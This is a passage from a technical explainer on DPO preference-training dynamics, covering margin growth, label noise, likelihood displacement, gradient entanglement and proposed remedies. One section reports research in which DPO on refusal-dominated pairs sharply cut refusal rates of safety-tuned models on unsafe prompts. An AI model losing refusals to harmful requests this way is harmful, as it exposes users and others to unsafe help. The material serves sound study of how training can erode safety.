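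Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that a judge with the current implicit reward would pick the rejected response. The weight is therefore largest for pairs where the implicit reward favors the rejected response.

| Margin | Probability of the opposite label | Weight | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 92% | 0.924β | 0.092 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5β | 0.05 |
| 2.5 | 7.6% | 0.076β | 0.0076 |
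| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0067β | 0.00067 |

Rafailov and colleagues give the correct gradient formula in their main text, but the appendix where they derive it has the two log-ratios inside σ in the wrong order. That order would give the largest weight to pairs that are already well separated.

As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, every pair has the same σ factor of 1/2 at the start. The factors differ only as the margins spread out, and the differences then become large. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs have a margin of 5 and the other ten have a margin of −5. The 90 have a combined weight of 0.6β and the ten have 9.9β, which is 94% of the total. This concentrates training on the model's remaining mistakes if the ten are hard but correctly labelled, or on labelling errors if their labels were swapped. The weight depends only on the margin, so it is the same in both cases.

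*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin to classify each pair as correctly labelled, reversed or a tie, and adjusts the training signal accordingly. Averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, models trained this way won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. A model whose implicit reward is wrong could override correct labels and so reinforce its own error. Cho and colleagues checked for this and report that the sorting stayed stable.

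β also affects how unequal the weights are, as *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows for a related loss without a reference model. Take two pairs whose log-probability gaps have changed by +25 and −25 since the start of training. At β = 0.1 the second pair has 12 times the weight of the first, but at β = 0.01 it has only 1.3 times the weight. Two runs with different β therefore differ in which examples they emphasise as well as in the size of their steps. *LSC-DPO* (2026) calls $\sigma(-m)$ the learning signal and proposes a rule for regulating it during training, so that its course depends less on the initial β.

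### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues tested removing the weight with a method called unlikelihood training. It raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second part. When the coefficient is 1, the update has the same bracketed term as DPO's but a constant weight, so a pair the model has already separated counts as much as a new one.

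Rafailov and colleagues included unlikelihood training in their sentiment experiment but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue experiments because it produced mostly meaningless text. The appendix shows two attempts to summarise Reddit posts, each of which soon degenerates into repetitions of the word "when". They attribute this to lowering probabilities without constraint. The unlikelihood loss can fall without limit as the rejected response becomes less likely, and nothing slows the process down.

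The comparison supports the claim that the weight matters, but two printed samples are little evidence of how often training fails this way. Removing the weight also removes the reference model from the gradient, so we can't tell from the comparison whether DPO needs a weight that shrinks as the margin grows or one based on change from the reference model. SimPO has no reference model but keeps a shrinking weight and trains usable models, which suggests that the shrinking matters more.

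### Growth with two responses

DPO's weight fades without ever reaching zero. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, calculate what this implies for the whole course of training. They imagine a policy that can write only two responses, the chosen and the rejected one, each with its own adjustable score. They also treat training as a continuous process instead of a series of steps. At each moment, the chosen response's score rises and the rejected one's falls by the same amount, in proportion to the weight. The margin then follows

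$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \beta^2\,\sigma(-m)$$

where $t$ is training time in units that include the learning rate. Starting from a margin of zero, the solution is

$$e^{m} + m = 1 + \beta^2 t$$

Once the margin is above 2 or 3, the exponential dominates and $m$ is roughly $\log(\beta^2 t)$. The margin reaches 2.5 when $\beta^2 t$ is 13.7, reaches 5 at 152, and reaches 7.5 at 1,815. Going from 2.5 to 5 takes about ten times as long as going from 0 to 2.5. The margin has no upper limit, which is consistent with the earlier result that the loss has no finite minimum when all the labels on a pair agree.

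IPO's loss gives the margin a target of 1/2. The margin follows $dm/dt = \beta^2(1 - 2m)$, so the push shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance and reverses if the margin overshoots. The margin therefore approaches 1/2 exponentially. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1/2 corresponds to a change of 5 in the log-probability gap.

Two versions of the IPO loss are in use. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) squares the difference between the margin and 1/2, while *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) squares the difference between the change in the gap and 1/(2β). Both have the same target, but at β = 0.1 the second loss is 100 times as large, so a learning rate that suits one version may not suit the other.

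IPO can bound the margin without bounding the change in the policy because, like DPO, it doesn't constrain responses that nobody compared. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a policy can minimise the IPO loss perfectly and still have an unlimited KL divergence from the reference model.

### Label noise

Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, the equation for DPO becomes

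$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \beta^2\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m)\big]$$

and the margin comes to rest where the two terms balance, at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 10% of labels flipped, this is log 9, or about 2.2. At that margin, a correct label has a weight of 0.1β and a flipped one has 0.9β, so nine correct labels offset one flipped label. Dividing by β = 0.1 puts the log-probability gap about 22 above the reference model's. Xu and colleagues describe the change from unlimited growth to a finite resting point as a phase transition. For IPO, the same noise only lowers the target from 0.5 to 0.4 and doesn't change how fast the margin approaches it.

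The resting point is the margin at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 90% preference for the chosen response. It would be the right margin if all the labels were honest and one judge in ten preferred the other response, so it can't be used to tell careless labelling from real disagreement.

Averaging over labels is a strong assumption, because most datasets have only one label per pair. A network that can learn the flipped pairs individually could keep raising every pair's margin, as measured against its recorded label.

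Label smoothing creates the same resting point without this assumption. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ε, which puts both terms of the equation into the loss for each pair. But cDPO didn't protect models from flipped labels in the experiments of *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). When the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%, preference accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% with DPO and from 63.5% to 55.3% with cDPO. Dr. DPO, the method the paper proposes, was more accurate throughout but lost nearly as much, falling from 66.2% to 58.8%.

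Flipped labels can also do little harm. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a DPO model's win rate against a fixed opponent on a planning task was 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped and 79.6% with 30% flipped. Before preference training, the model's win rate was 47.7%. A few flipped labels may therefore change the margin a lot without ruining the model's responses.

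### Tests on language models

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions mainly on Qwen3-8B, training it with LoRA on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 mathematics problems. They tracked the log-probability gap, using β = 0.1 for DPO and the equivalent setting for IPO. After 2,000 steps the gap was 1,540 with DPO, while with IPO it fluctuated around the predicted value of 5. They repeated the comparison on six more models, covering five families in all (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek). The final gap in these six was 204 to 629 with DPO and 0.5 to 7.2 with IPO.

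DPO and IPO differ clearly in every model, but the results don't show that any model family's margins grow faster than another's. Repeating the DPO run on Qwen3-8B with four random seeds gave gaps of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps, a much wider range than the one across the other six models.

The noise experiment is the best quantitative test.

| Labels flipped | Predicted resting margin | Predicted gap at β = 0.1 | Measured gap | Predicted gap × 4.4 |
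|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | 1,041 | none |
| 5% | 2.9 | 29 | 114 | 130 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 14 | 64 | 61 |

Flipping 5% of the labels reduced the final gap to about a ninth, and more noise reduced it further, as predicted. But the measured gaps were roughly four times the predicted size, so Xu and colleagues divided β by 4.4, a constant they had fitted to the run without noise. With that one constant, the formula comes close to the measured gaps in all three noisy runs.

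The constant doesn't carry over to other settings. With 10% noise, the final gap was 44 on the full mathematics dataset, 41 on simpler word problems and 46 on programming problems, about twice the uncorrected prediction. In an experiment with 60,000 chat pairs and a label-smoothed version of SimPO, the gaps were 21 to 36 times the prediction. Xu and colleagues present this as part of a trend with dataset size, but moving from 500 problems to the full mathematics dataset had shifted the constant in the opposite direction. They acknowledge that nobody can yet predict the constant.

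The evidence that the growth is logarithmic is weaker than the evidence that it is large. A logarithmic curve accounted for 85% of the variation in the main run. In shorter runs with several responses per prompt, it fitted better than a straight line in two cases and worse in one, and the paper calls this evidence inconclusive. With exactly two responses per prompt, the case closest to the theory, the gap grew from 11 at step 50 to 156 at step 300. It increased 14-fold while the number of steps increased sixfold, whereas the equation predicts growth that slows from the start. The gradual rise in the learning rate over the first 50 steps isn't enough to explain the difference.

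The size of the gaps also suggests that the pairs didn't grow independently. A gap of 1,540 corresponds to a margin of about 154, ignoring whatever gap the reference model had. At that margin a pair's weight is around $10^{-67}$ times β, so its own gradient can't have pushed it there. In a real network, each pair also moves when training changes the shared weights for other pairs. With plain gradient descent, the margin of pair $j$ follows

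$$\frac{dm_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_i)\; v_j \cdot v_i$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $v_i$ is the gradient of pair $i$'s log-probability gap. If the gradients of two pairs point in similar directions, a step on one raises the margin of both. A pair with practically no weight of its own can therefore keep gaining from the hard pairs that remain. The AdamW optimiser, which these runs used, adds to this by enlarging steps when gradients become small.

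The experiments are good evidence that DPO's margins can become very large, that IPO's stay small, and that label noise limits the size of DPO's margins. They don't establish a formula for the margin at a given step.

### What the two-response model leaves out

When there are only two possible responses, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses sum to one. A rising margin therefore means the chosen response's probability rises, so likelihood displacement can't occur in the two-response model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

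Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, follow the two log-probabilities separately. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A small DPO step on one pair changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to $\|s_w\|^2 - s_w \cdot s_l$, and the margin in proportion to $\|s_w - s_l\|^2$. The step therefore raises that pair's margin whenever the two gradients differ, but it can raise or lower the chosen log-probability. If $\|s_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|s_l\|^2$ is 9 and $s_w \cdot s_l$ is 5, the chosen log-probability falls by 1 unit, the rejected one falls by 4, and the gap between them grows by 3.

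A slightly larger toy model is enough to produce the effect. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses first became more likely, then less likely, and the lost probability went to the two unseen responses.

### Reading a training curve

If the average margin rises quickly and then appears to level off, it may still be growing logarithmically, which looks almost flat on an ordinary plot. Plotting the margin against the logarithm of the step number would turn such growth into a straight line. The curve may also have flattened because the learning rate fell to nearly zero, as it does at the end of most schedules. Training further from the same checkpoint at a constant learning rate tests for this.

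When conflicting labels cause a plateau, individual gradients remain large and cancel only on average. At the resting point for 10% noise, the flipped pairs still have a weight of 0.9β. If every pair has instead reached a margin of 5, all the weights are below 0.01β. Recording the weights of individual pairs, or the size of the gradient for each batch, can distinguish the two cases. Kruzhilov's threshold, below which updates become negligible, could also explain a plateau with small gradients. None of these checks shows that the policy has stopped changing, because the margin stays constant if the chosen and rejected responses lose probability at the same rate.

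The logged margin often spikes because of which pairs are in the batch. For example, an average over four pairs can jump because one of them has very long responses. The margin can also drop suddenly when the training code replaces the reference model. Measuring the margin on a fixed set of pairs against the original reference model rules out both causes.

If the spike or drop is still there, the policy has changed, possibly because of other pairs. In the sum above, a step on pair $i$ lowers the margin of pair $j$ when $v_j \cdot v_i$ is negative. Xu and colleagues tracked 50 mathematics pairs and counted those whose gap rose above 100 and later fell back below it. They found four under ordinary DPO and 42 when they reduced the influence of the rejected response to 75%. Such a curve can show when the interference happened, but finding the part of the network responsible requires other methods.

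Comparing training margins with held-out margins is more informative, but the interpretation depends on when the code records them. The code normally computes a batch's margin before updating on that batch, so during the first pass through the data, the training margins come from pairs the model has not yet trained on. They should stay close to held-out margins from the same source. If they don't, the two sets probably differ in their responses or labels. A gap that opens on the second pass is evidence that the model has learned something specific to the training pairs.

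Label noise makes that evidence easier to interpret. If 10% of labels are flipped at random and a model learns only the true preferences, its reward accuracy can't exceed about 90% on either set. Training accuracy well above 90% means the model has memorised some of the flipped labels.

The average held-out margin can also rise while the held-out loss gets worse. Suppose a model orders 90% of held-out pairs correctly, each with a margin of 2.2, and 10% incorrectly, each with a margin of −2.2. The average margin is 1.76 and the average loss is 0.33. If the margins grow to 5 and −5, the average margin rises to 4.0 and reward accuracy stays at 90%, but the loss rises to 0.51 because the model has become overconfident on the pairs it gets wrong. Plotting the held-out loss next to the margin makes this problem visible.

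Neither curve measures how well the model writes. In the experiment with 60,000 chat pairs, Xu and colleagues varied label smoothing and obtained final gaps from 341 to 1,605, but the best preference accuracy in every run was between 49% and 52%. On difficult competition mathematics, the correlation between a model's margin and its accuracy was only about 0.13.

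## Detecting a chosen response that becomes less likely

Suppose two runs at β = 0.1 reach a margin of 2.5 on the same pair. In the first, the chosen response's log-probability rises by 12.5 and the rejected one's falls by 12.5. In the second, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 30.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Change in chosen log-probability | +12.5 | −5 |
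| Change in rejected log-probability | −12.5 | −30 |
| Margin | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Loss | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Gradient weight | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| Probability of the chosen response | about 270,000 times higher | about 150 times lower |

In the second run, the probability of the chosen response falls while the margin rises, which is called likelihood displacement. The loss and the gradient weight depend only on the margin, so neither can be used to detect it.

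### What to record

The basic check is to log the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately and compare them with their values before training. In TRL, a negative `rewards/chosen` means the chosen responses have become less likely on average. One very long response can dominate this average, so it also helps to log the median change and the share of pairs whose chosen response became less likely.

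The check needs a fixed set of training pairs and a fixed set of held-out pairs. If the chosen responses become more likely in the training pairs but less likely in the held-out pairs, the model has probably memorised particular responses. If they become less likely in both sets, training has shifted the model away from that kind of response in general.

The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses don't show where the lost probability went. A response with a log-probability of −120 has a probability of about $10^{-52}$, so the model would almost never have written it word for word anyway. It matters more whether the model still writes responses with the same meaning. To check this, one can score paraphrases of the chosen responses, and sample responses to the same prompts before and after training and sort them by meaning. For one-word answers, one can read the model's whole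 next-token distribution directly.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They trained three models with DPO, using a single prompt in each run. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. The table gives the chosen token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

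| Model | Chosen over rejected | Before | Lowest | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

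The size of a fall in the chosen response's probability is a poor guide to the harm it does. The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the model still answered yes. A much smaller fall in Gemma-2B moved some probability to the opposite answer.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain displacement by the overlap between $s_w$ and $s_l$, the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. As we saw when following the margin, a small DPO step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to $\|s_w\|^2 - s_w \cdot s_l$, so the chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine similarity of the two gradients exceeds $\|s_w\| / \|s_l\|$. If the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one, a similarity above 0.5 is enough. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected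 gradient was longer.

The rejected log-probability changes in proportion to $s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_l\|^2$, so both responses can become more likely if the chosen gradient is much longer than the rejected one. This is a concern in safety training, where the aim may be to suppress the rejected response, because the margin can rise even as a dangerous answer becomes more likely.

The gradients overlap most where the two responses share tokens. Suppose the responses differ by one word in the middle. Before that word, the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses cancel because the contexts are identical. At that word, training makes the chosen token more likely. After it, training raises the probability of the shared tokens in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one. If the model assigns the shared ending a higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one,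 the downward effect is stronger, because less likely tokens have larger gradients. Yuan and colleagues prove in a simplified model that the ending then becomes less likely in the chosen response, and that the decrease grows with the length of the ending.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were single tokens ("Positive" or "Negative"), the chosen response became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words, the chosen response became less likely, and its likelihood fell further with the longer of two endings, "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the chosen and rejected responses also became more similar as the ending got longer.

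The direction of these effects supports the theory, but the exact condition failed. In both cases with a shared ending, $s_w \cdot s_l$ stayed below the threshold, so the chosen response should have become more likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. Another possible reason is that the condition covers a step on one pair, whereas the training data contained many. The correct response for a happy tweet was the rejected response for an unhappy one, so steps on other pairs made the same words less likely.

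### Similar hidden states

Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to the model's representations. For a one-token response, the model turns the prompt into a final hidden state $h$ and scores each token $z$ by the dot product of $h$ with that token's output vector $W_z$. The normalising terms cancel in the log-probability gap between the chosen token $w$ and the rejected token $l$, leaving $(W_w - W_l) \cdot h$. If $h$ can move freely, gradient descent moves it along $W_w - W_l$, and the score of every token $z$ changes in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$. The score rises when this product is positive, regardless of what the token means.

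In an invented example with one-dimensional vectors, the output values are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and a constant is added to each score so that the probabilities start at 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes $h$ in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. After $h$ moves by 2, "No" falls to 0.25, "Never" falls to 0.002 and "Yes" rises to 0.75. The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, which lowers the loss. Both become less likely because their vectors are so similar that the only way to widen the gap here is to move $h$ away from both.

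Training also changes the output vectors. This change alone always raises the chosen token's log-probability, by an amount proportional to $\|h\|^2 (1 - \pi_w + \pi_l)$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. The two theories are therefore compatible. Yuan and colleagues prove that a chosen token becomes more likely when only the last layer trains, and Razin and colleagues show how it can become less likely when the hidden states also change.

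For longer responses, the gradient at each position of the output layer is the hidden state times a vector of prediction errors. The overlap between two responses is therefore a sum of dot products between their hidden states, with coefficients that depend on the errors. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients to be mostly positive and set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES),

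$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and the rejected response. It has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients, and higher values predict more displacement. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

The score also depends on length, because hidden states in current models tend to point in similar directions. In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same unit vector, a pair with a 50-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected response has a score of 5,000 − 2,500 = 2,500. If the 100-token response is the chosen one instead, the score is 5,000 − 10,000 = −5,000. In real data, the pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response.

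To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each set. The higher the scores in a set, the more the chosen log-probability fell, and on the lowest-scoring set it rose. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden states, did not predict displacement. Edit distance is therefore a poor way to screen an ordinary chat dataset, but this result doesn't refute the account of shared endings, which concerns nearly identical responses.

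The most worrying experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" used two models that already refused most unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Refusals were labelled as preferable, so no pair rewarded compliance over refusal. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts.

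Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Most of those pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal, so a simple rule that keeps such pairs might have much of the same effect. But the CHES score needs no refusal classifier, so it could also be applied to data where nobody knows in advance which similarity matters.

### The squeezing effect

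The rejected response's push down also affects tokens outside the pair. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. Suppose each token has its own adjustable score, and a step lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $l$. The step lowers that token's score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. After normalisation, the log-probability of another token $i$ changes in proportion to

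$$\pi_i + \pi_l - \sum_j \pi_j^2$$

Every token for which this is negative loses probability, although the step was meant to lower only $l$. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and push down the last one. The sum of their squares is 0.54, so only the first token gains. After a large step of size 2, the probabilities are 0.875, 0.092, 0.033 and 0.0004. The second and third tokens have each lost more than half their probability, and all the lost probability has gone to the first token, which was already the most likely.

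The effect is strongest when the rejected token is unlikely and the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens. If the rejected token instead has a probability of 0.5 and the others have 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.365 and all the other tokens gain probability. Fixed datasets are therefore riskier than responses sampled from the policy, because another model's rejected responses often contain tokens the policy would rarely write. DPO's weight doesn't reduce this risk at the start of training, when every margin is zero however unlikely the rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, calls such responses easy negatives and argues that DPO leaves their gradients too large and noisy.

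When both responses have the same preceding tokens, the push on the chosen token cancels the changes to all the other scores. Squeezing must therefore arise after the responses diverge, and it can affect the chosen response only through the weights that the two contexts share. It can't explain the results with "No" and "Never", because their contexts don't diverge.

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs and, for 500 of the prompts, tracked the probability of the original responses, paraphrases and unrelated text. All of these became less likely during DPO. The probability of paraphrases of the chosen response fell faster than that of the chosen response itself, so the lost probability did not go to those paraphrases.

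To find where the lost probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. The sum of these rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). The model had become more confident in its top choices, as squeezing predicts, which can make it repeat phrases. But these tokens don't form an actual response, because the model predicted each one from the chosen response's earlier words rather than its own. Eight epochs is also much longer than a typical DPO run.

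### How far the accounts agree

The gradient condition follows from calculus for a sufficiently small step on a single pair. The other two accounts explain why the condition fails. Similar hidden states increase the overlap between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses, and unlikely rejected tokens make the rejected response's gradient longer. Ren and Sutherland describe their conclusions as consistent with those of Razin and colleagues.

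The accounts do imply different choices of data. The squeezing account favours pairs sampled from the policy, because the policy already assigns their rejected responses fairly high probability. But the refusal experiment used such pairs, and displacement was severe because the two responses in a pair were often alike. Sampling from the policy can therefore reduce squeezing but increase the displacement caused by similar responses.

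Comparing groups of pairs within a run can help tell the causes apart. If the chosen responses lose the most probability in pairs with high CHES scores, similarity is probably responsible. If they lose the most where the rejected response was initially very unlikely per token, and the model's top choices gain probability, squeezing is the better explanation. The groups should have similar response lengths, since length affects both measures.

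### Falls that continue

A chosen response's log-probability can keep falling after early training. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, followed individual responses while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first of four epochs, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three.

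In that setting, waiting would not have helped. However, the run used β = 0.01, so the log-probability gap has to change by 250 to produce a margin of 2.5. The push on each pair therefore stayed strong for far longer than it would at β = 0.1. The figure also can't show falls that reverse within the first epoch, because it compares the model only at the end of each epoch.

The responses also got worse. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to those of the untrained model 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Displacement and over-optimisation increased together, so the experiment can't establish that displacement caused the over-optimisation.

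### Remedies that change the balance of the update

Chen and colleagues, whose analysis follows the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, put most of the remedies into one formula in 2026. They write the update for any of these losses as $d_w s_w - d_l s_l$. The gradients $s_w$ and $s_l$ depend on the model and the data, while the loss determines only the two coefficients, which they call incentives. In DPO, the incentives are always equal. When the gradients have a positive cosine similarity $\rho$, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise if

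$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. It narrows as the gradients become more alike and shrinks to a single point when they are parallel.

In the earlier example with $\|s_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|s_l\|^2 = 9$ and $s_w \cdot s_l = 5$, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both responses become less likely. The table shows what happens at other ratios, with the rejected incentive rescaled to 1 when the ratio is at least 1.5.

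| Loss | $d_w$ | $d_l$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 |
| DPO-Positive with λ = 0.05, β = 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 | +1 | −1.5 |
| DPO-Positive with λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 6 | 1 | +19 | +21 |

DPO-Shift, a variant from 2025, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor below one, which weakens the downward push on that response throughout training. With a factor of 0.75, the first of the two opening runs now has the lower loss, at 0.106 against 0.160 for the second. But the contrast between the responses is weaker, and the gap in the table grows by 2 per step instead of 3. The same setting also made the gaps less stable in Xu and colleagues' mathematics runs.

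DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. The penalty is λ times the shortfall, and it is subtracted from the margin inside the loss. The first opening run has no shortfall, so its loss stays at 0.079. The second has a shortfall of 5, so at λ = 0.5 the penalty of 2.5 cancels its whole margin and raises the loss to 0.693. But until the shortfall is gone, a large λ can also make the rejected response more likely, and can raise it even faster than the chosen one, as the last row of the table shows.

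Other losses add an SFT term that raises the chosen response's log-probability at every step. Yuan and colleagues ran experiments with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries. DPO made the chosen responses less likely, while all four losses with an explicit term for the chosen response, including DPO-Positive, made them more likely. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals further.

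Since the best ratio depends on the gradients, a fixed setting can't suit every pair. Yuan and colleagues proposed dividing each gradient by its length, which makes the ratio $\|s_l\| / \|s_w\|$, a value always inside the band. Chen and colleagues reached the same target ratio and used it in a method called reward calibration. The method estimates the two lengths from the output layer, averages them over recent steps and rescales the gradients without changing the loss value.

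With calibration, the chosen response became less likely in fewer runs, but the effect on benchmarks is harder to judge. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44, mostly because the uncalibrated run had failed. That run scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, where most other methods scored around 60%. On three of the six benchmarks, its score matched that of another failed run, trained with a different loss, to two decimal places. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the baseline worked, the average rose only from 44.80 to 45.28. These results support calibration as protection against bad runs, but they aren't evidence that displacement normally lowers a model's average by 12 points.

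### Replacing the KL penalty

Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty in DPO's derivation with another f-divergence. An f-divergence measures the distance between the policy and the reference model by applying a function $f$ to the ratio $t = \pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and averaging over the reference model's responses. The KL divergence uses $f(t) = t \log t$. For a general $f$, the implicit reward is $\beta f'(t)$ instead of $\beta \log t$, up to a constant.

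The DPO loss depends only on responses that were compared. Pipano and colleagues prove that it also follows from a different objective, which penalises movement only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it. Moving probability to that response neither lowers the reward nor adds a penalty, so the policy can lower $t$ for the responses in the dataset until $f$ reaches its minimum. For the KL divergence this is at $t = 1/e$, so the chosen response ends up with at most 37% of its original probability. To avoid this, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above, though they acknowledge that they haven't proved this condition sufficient. The condition also describes optimal policies, which training may not reach.

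The SquaredPO loss uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2 / 2$, which has its minimum at 1 and isn't convex. Its implicit reward is $\beta (\log t)/t$, so its effective β grows as a response becomes less likely. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 4.21% continued to do so under SquaredPO, compared with 99.63% under DPO. Chosen responses still became less likely on average, but by much less than under DPO.

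The formula suggests that part of this improvement comes from SquaredPO keeping the policy much closer to the reference model. At β = 0.01, a fall of 5 in the rejected log-probability adds 7.4 to the quantity inside σ, compared with 0.05 under DPO, so training on that pair practically stops. The reward for a chosen response also peaks once the response is $e$ times as likely as before. SquaredPO's win rate against the untrained model was 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% after one, two and four epochs, so it avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the starting model. A DPO run with a larger β, or one stopped at the same KL divergence, would show how much the new penalty adds.

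### Changing the data or the starting model

Ren and Sutherland changed the SFT stage rather than the loss. They trained on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began to lower their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model lost slightly to one trained on the chosen responses alone, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The likelihood of other responses also fell more slowly during DPO, as the squeezing account predicts.

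The two data remedies address different causes. Filtering by CHES removes pairs whose responses are too similar, while the extra SFT protects against rejected responses that are too unlikely. Both also change what the model learns, so better answers may not be due to reduced displacement alone.

### Is displacement always harmful?

Maximising the KL-regularised objective can require making the chosen response less likely. In the three-response example, the optimal policy makes A less likely, even though A beats C, because B is better than A. A preference pair only shows that one response is better than the other, so the chosen response may be mediocre.

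Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) connect displacement with useful learning in *Differential Information*. They divide the policy's probability for each response by the reference model's and rescale the ratios to sum to one. The resulting distribution describes what the update added. They argue that the update reinforces what the model already favoured if this distribution is concentrated on a few responses (low entropy), and smooths the policy if it is spread over many (high entropy).

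Suppose the reference model gives one good answer a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each. By this measure, an update to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.30, close to the maximum of 1.39, while an update to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.66. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, most of them will be the first answer, which the first update makes less likely. This is displacement, but if all four answers are good, the only effect is more variety.

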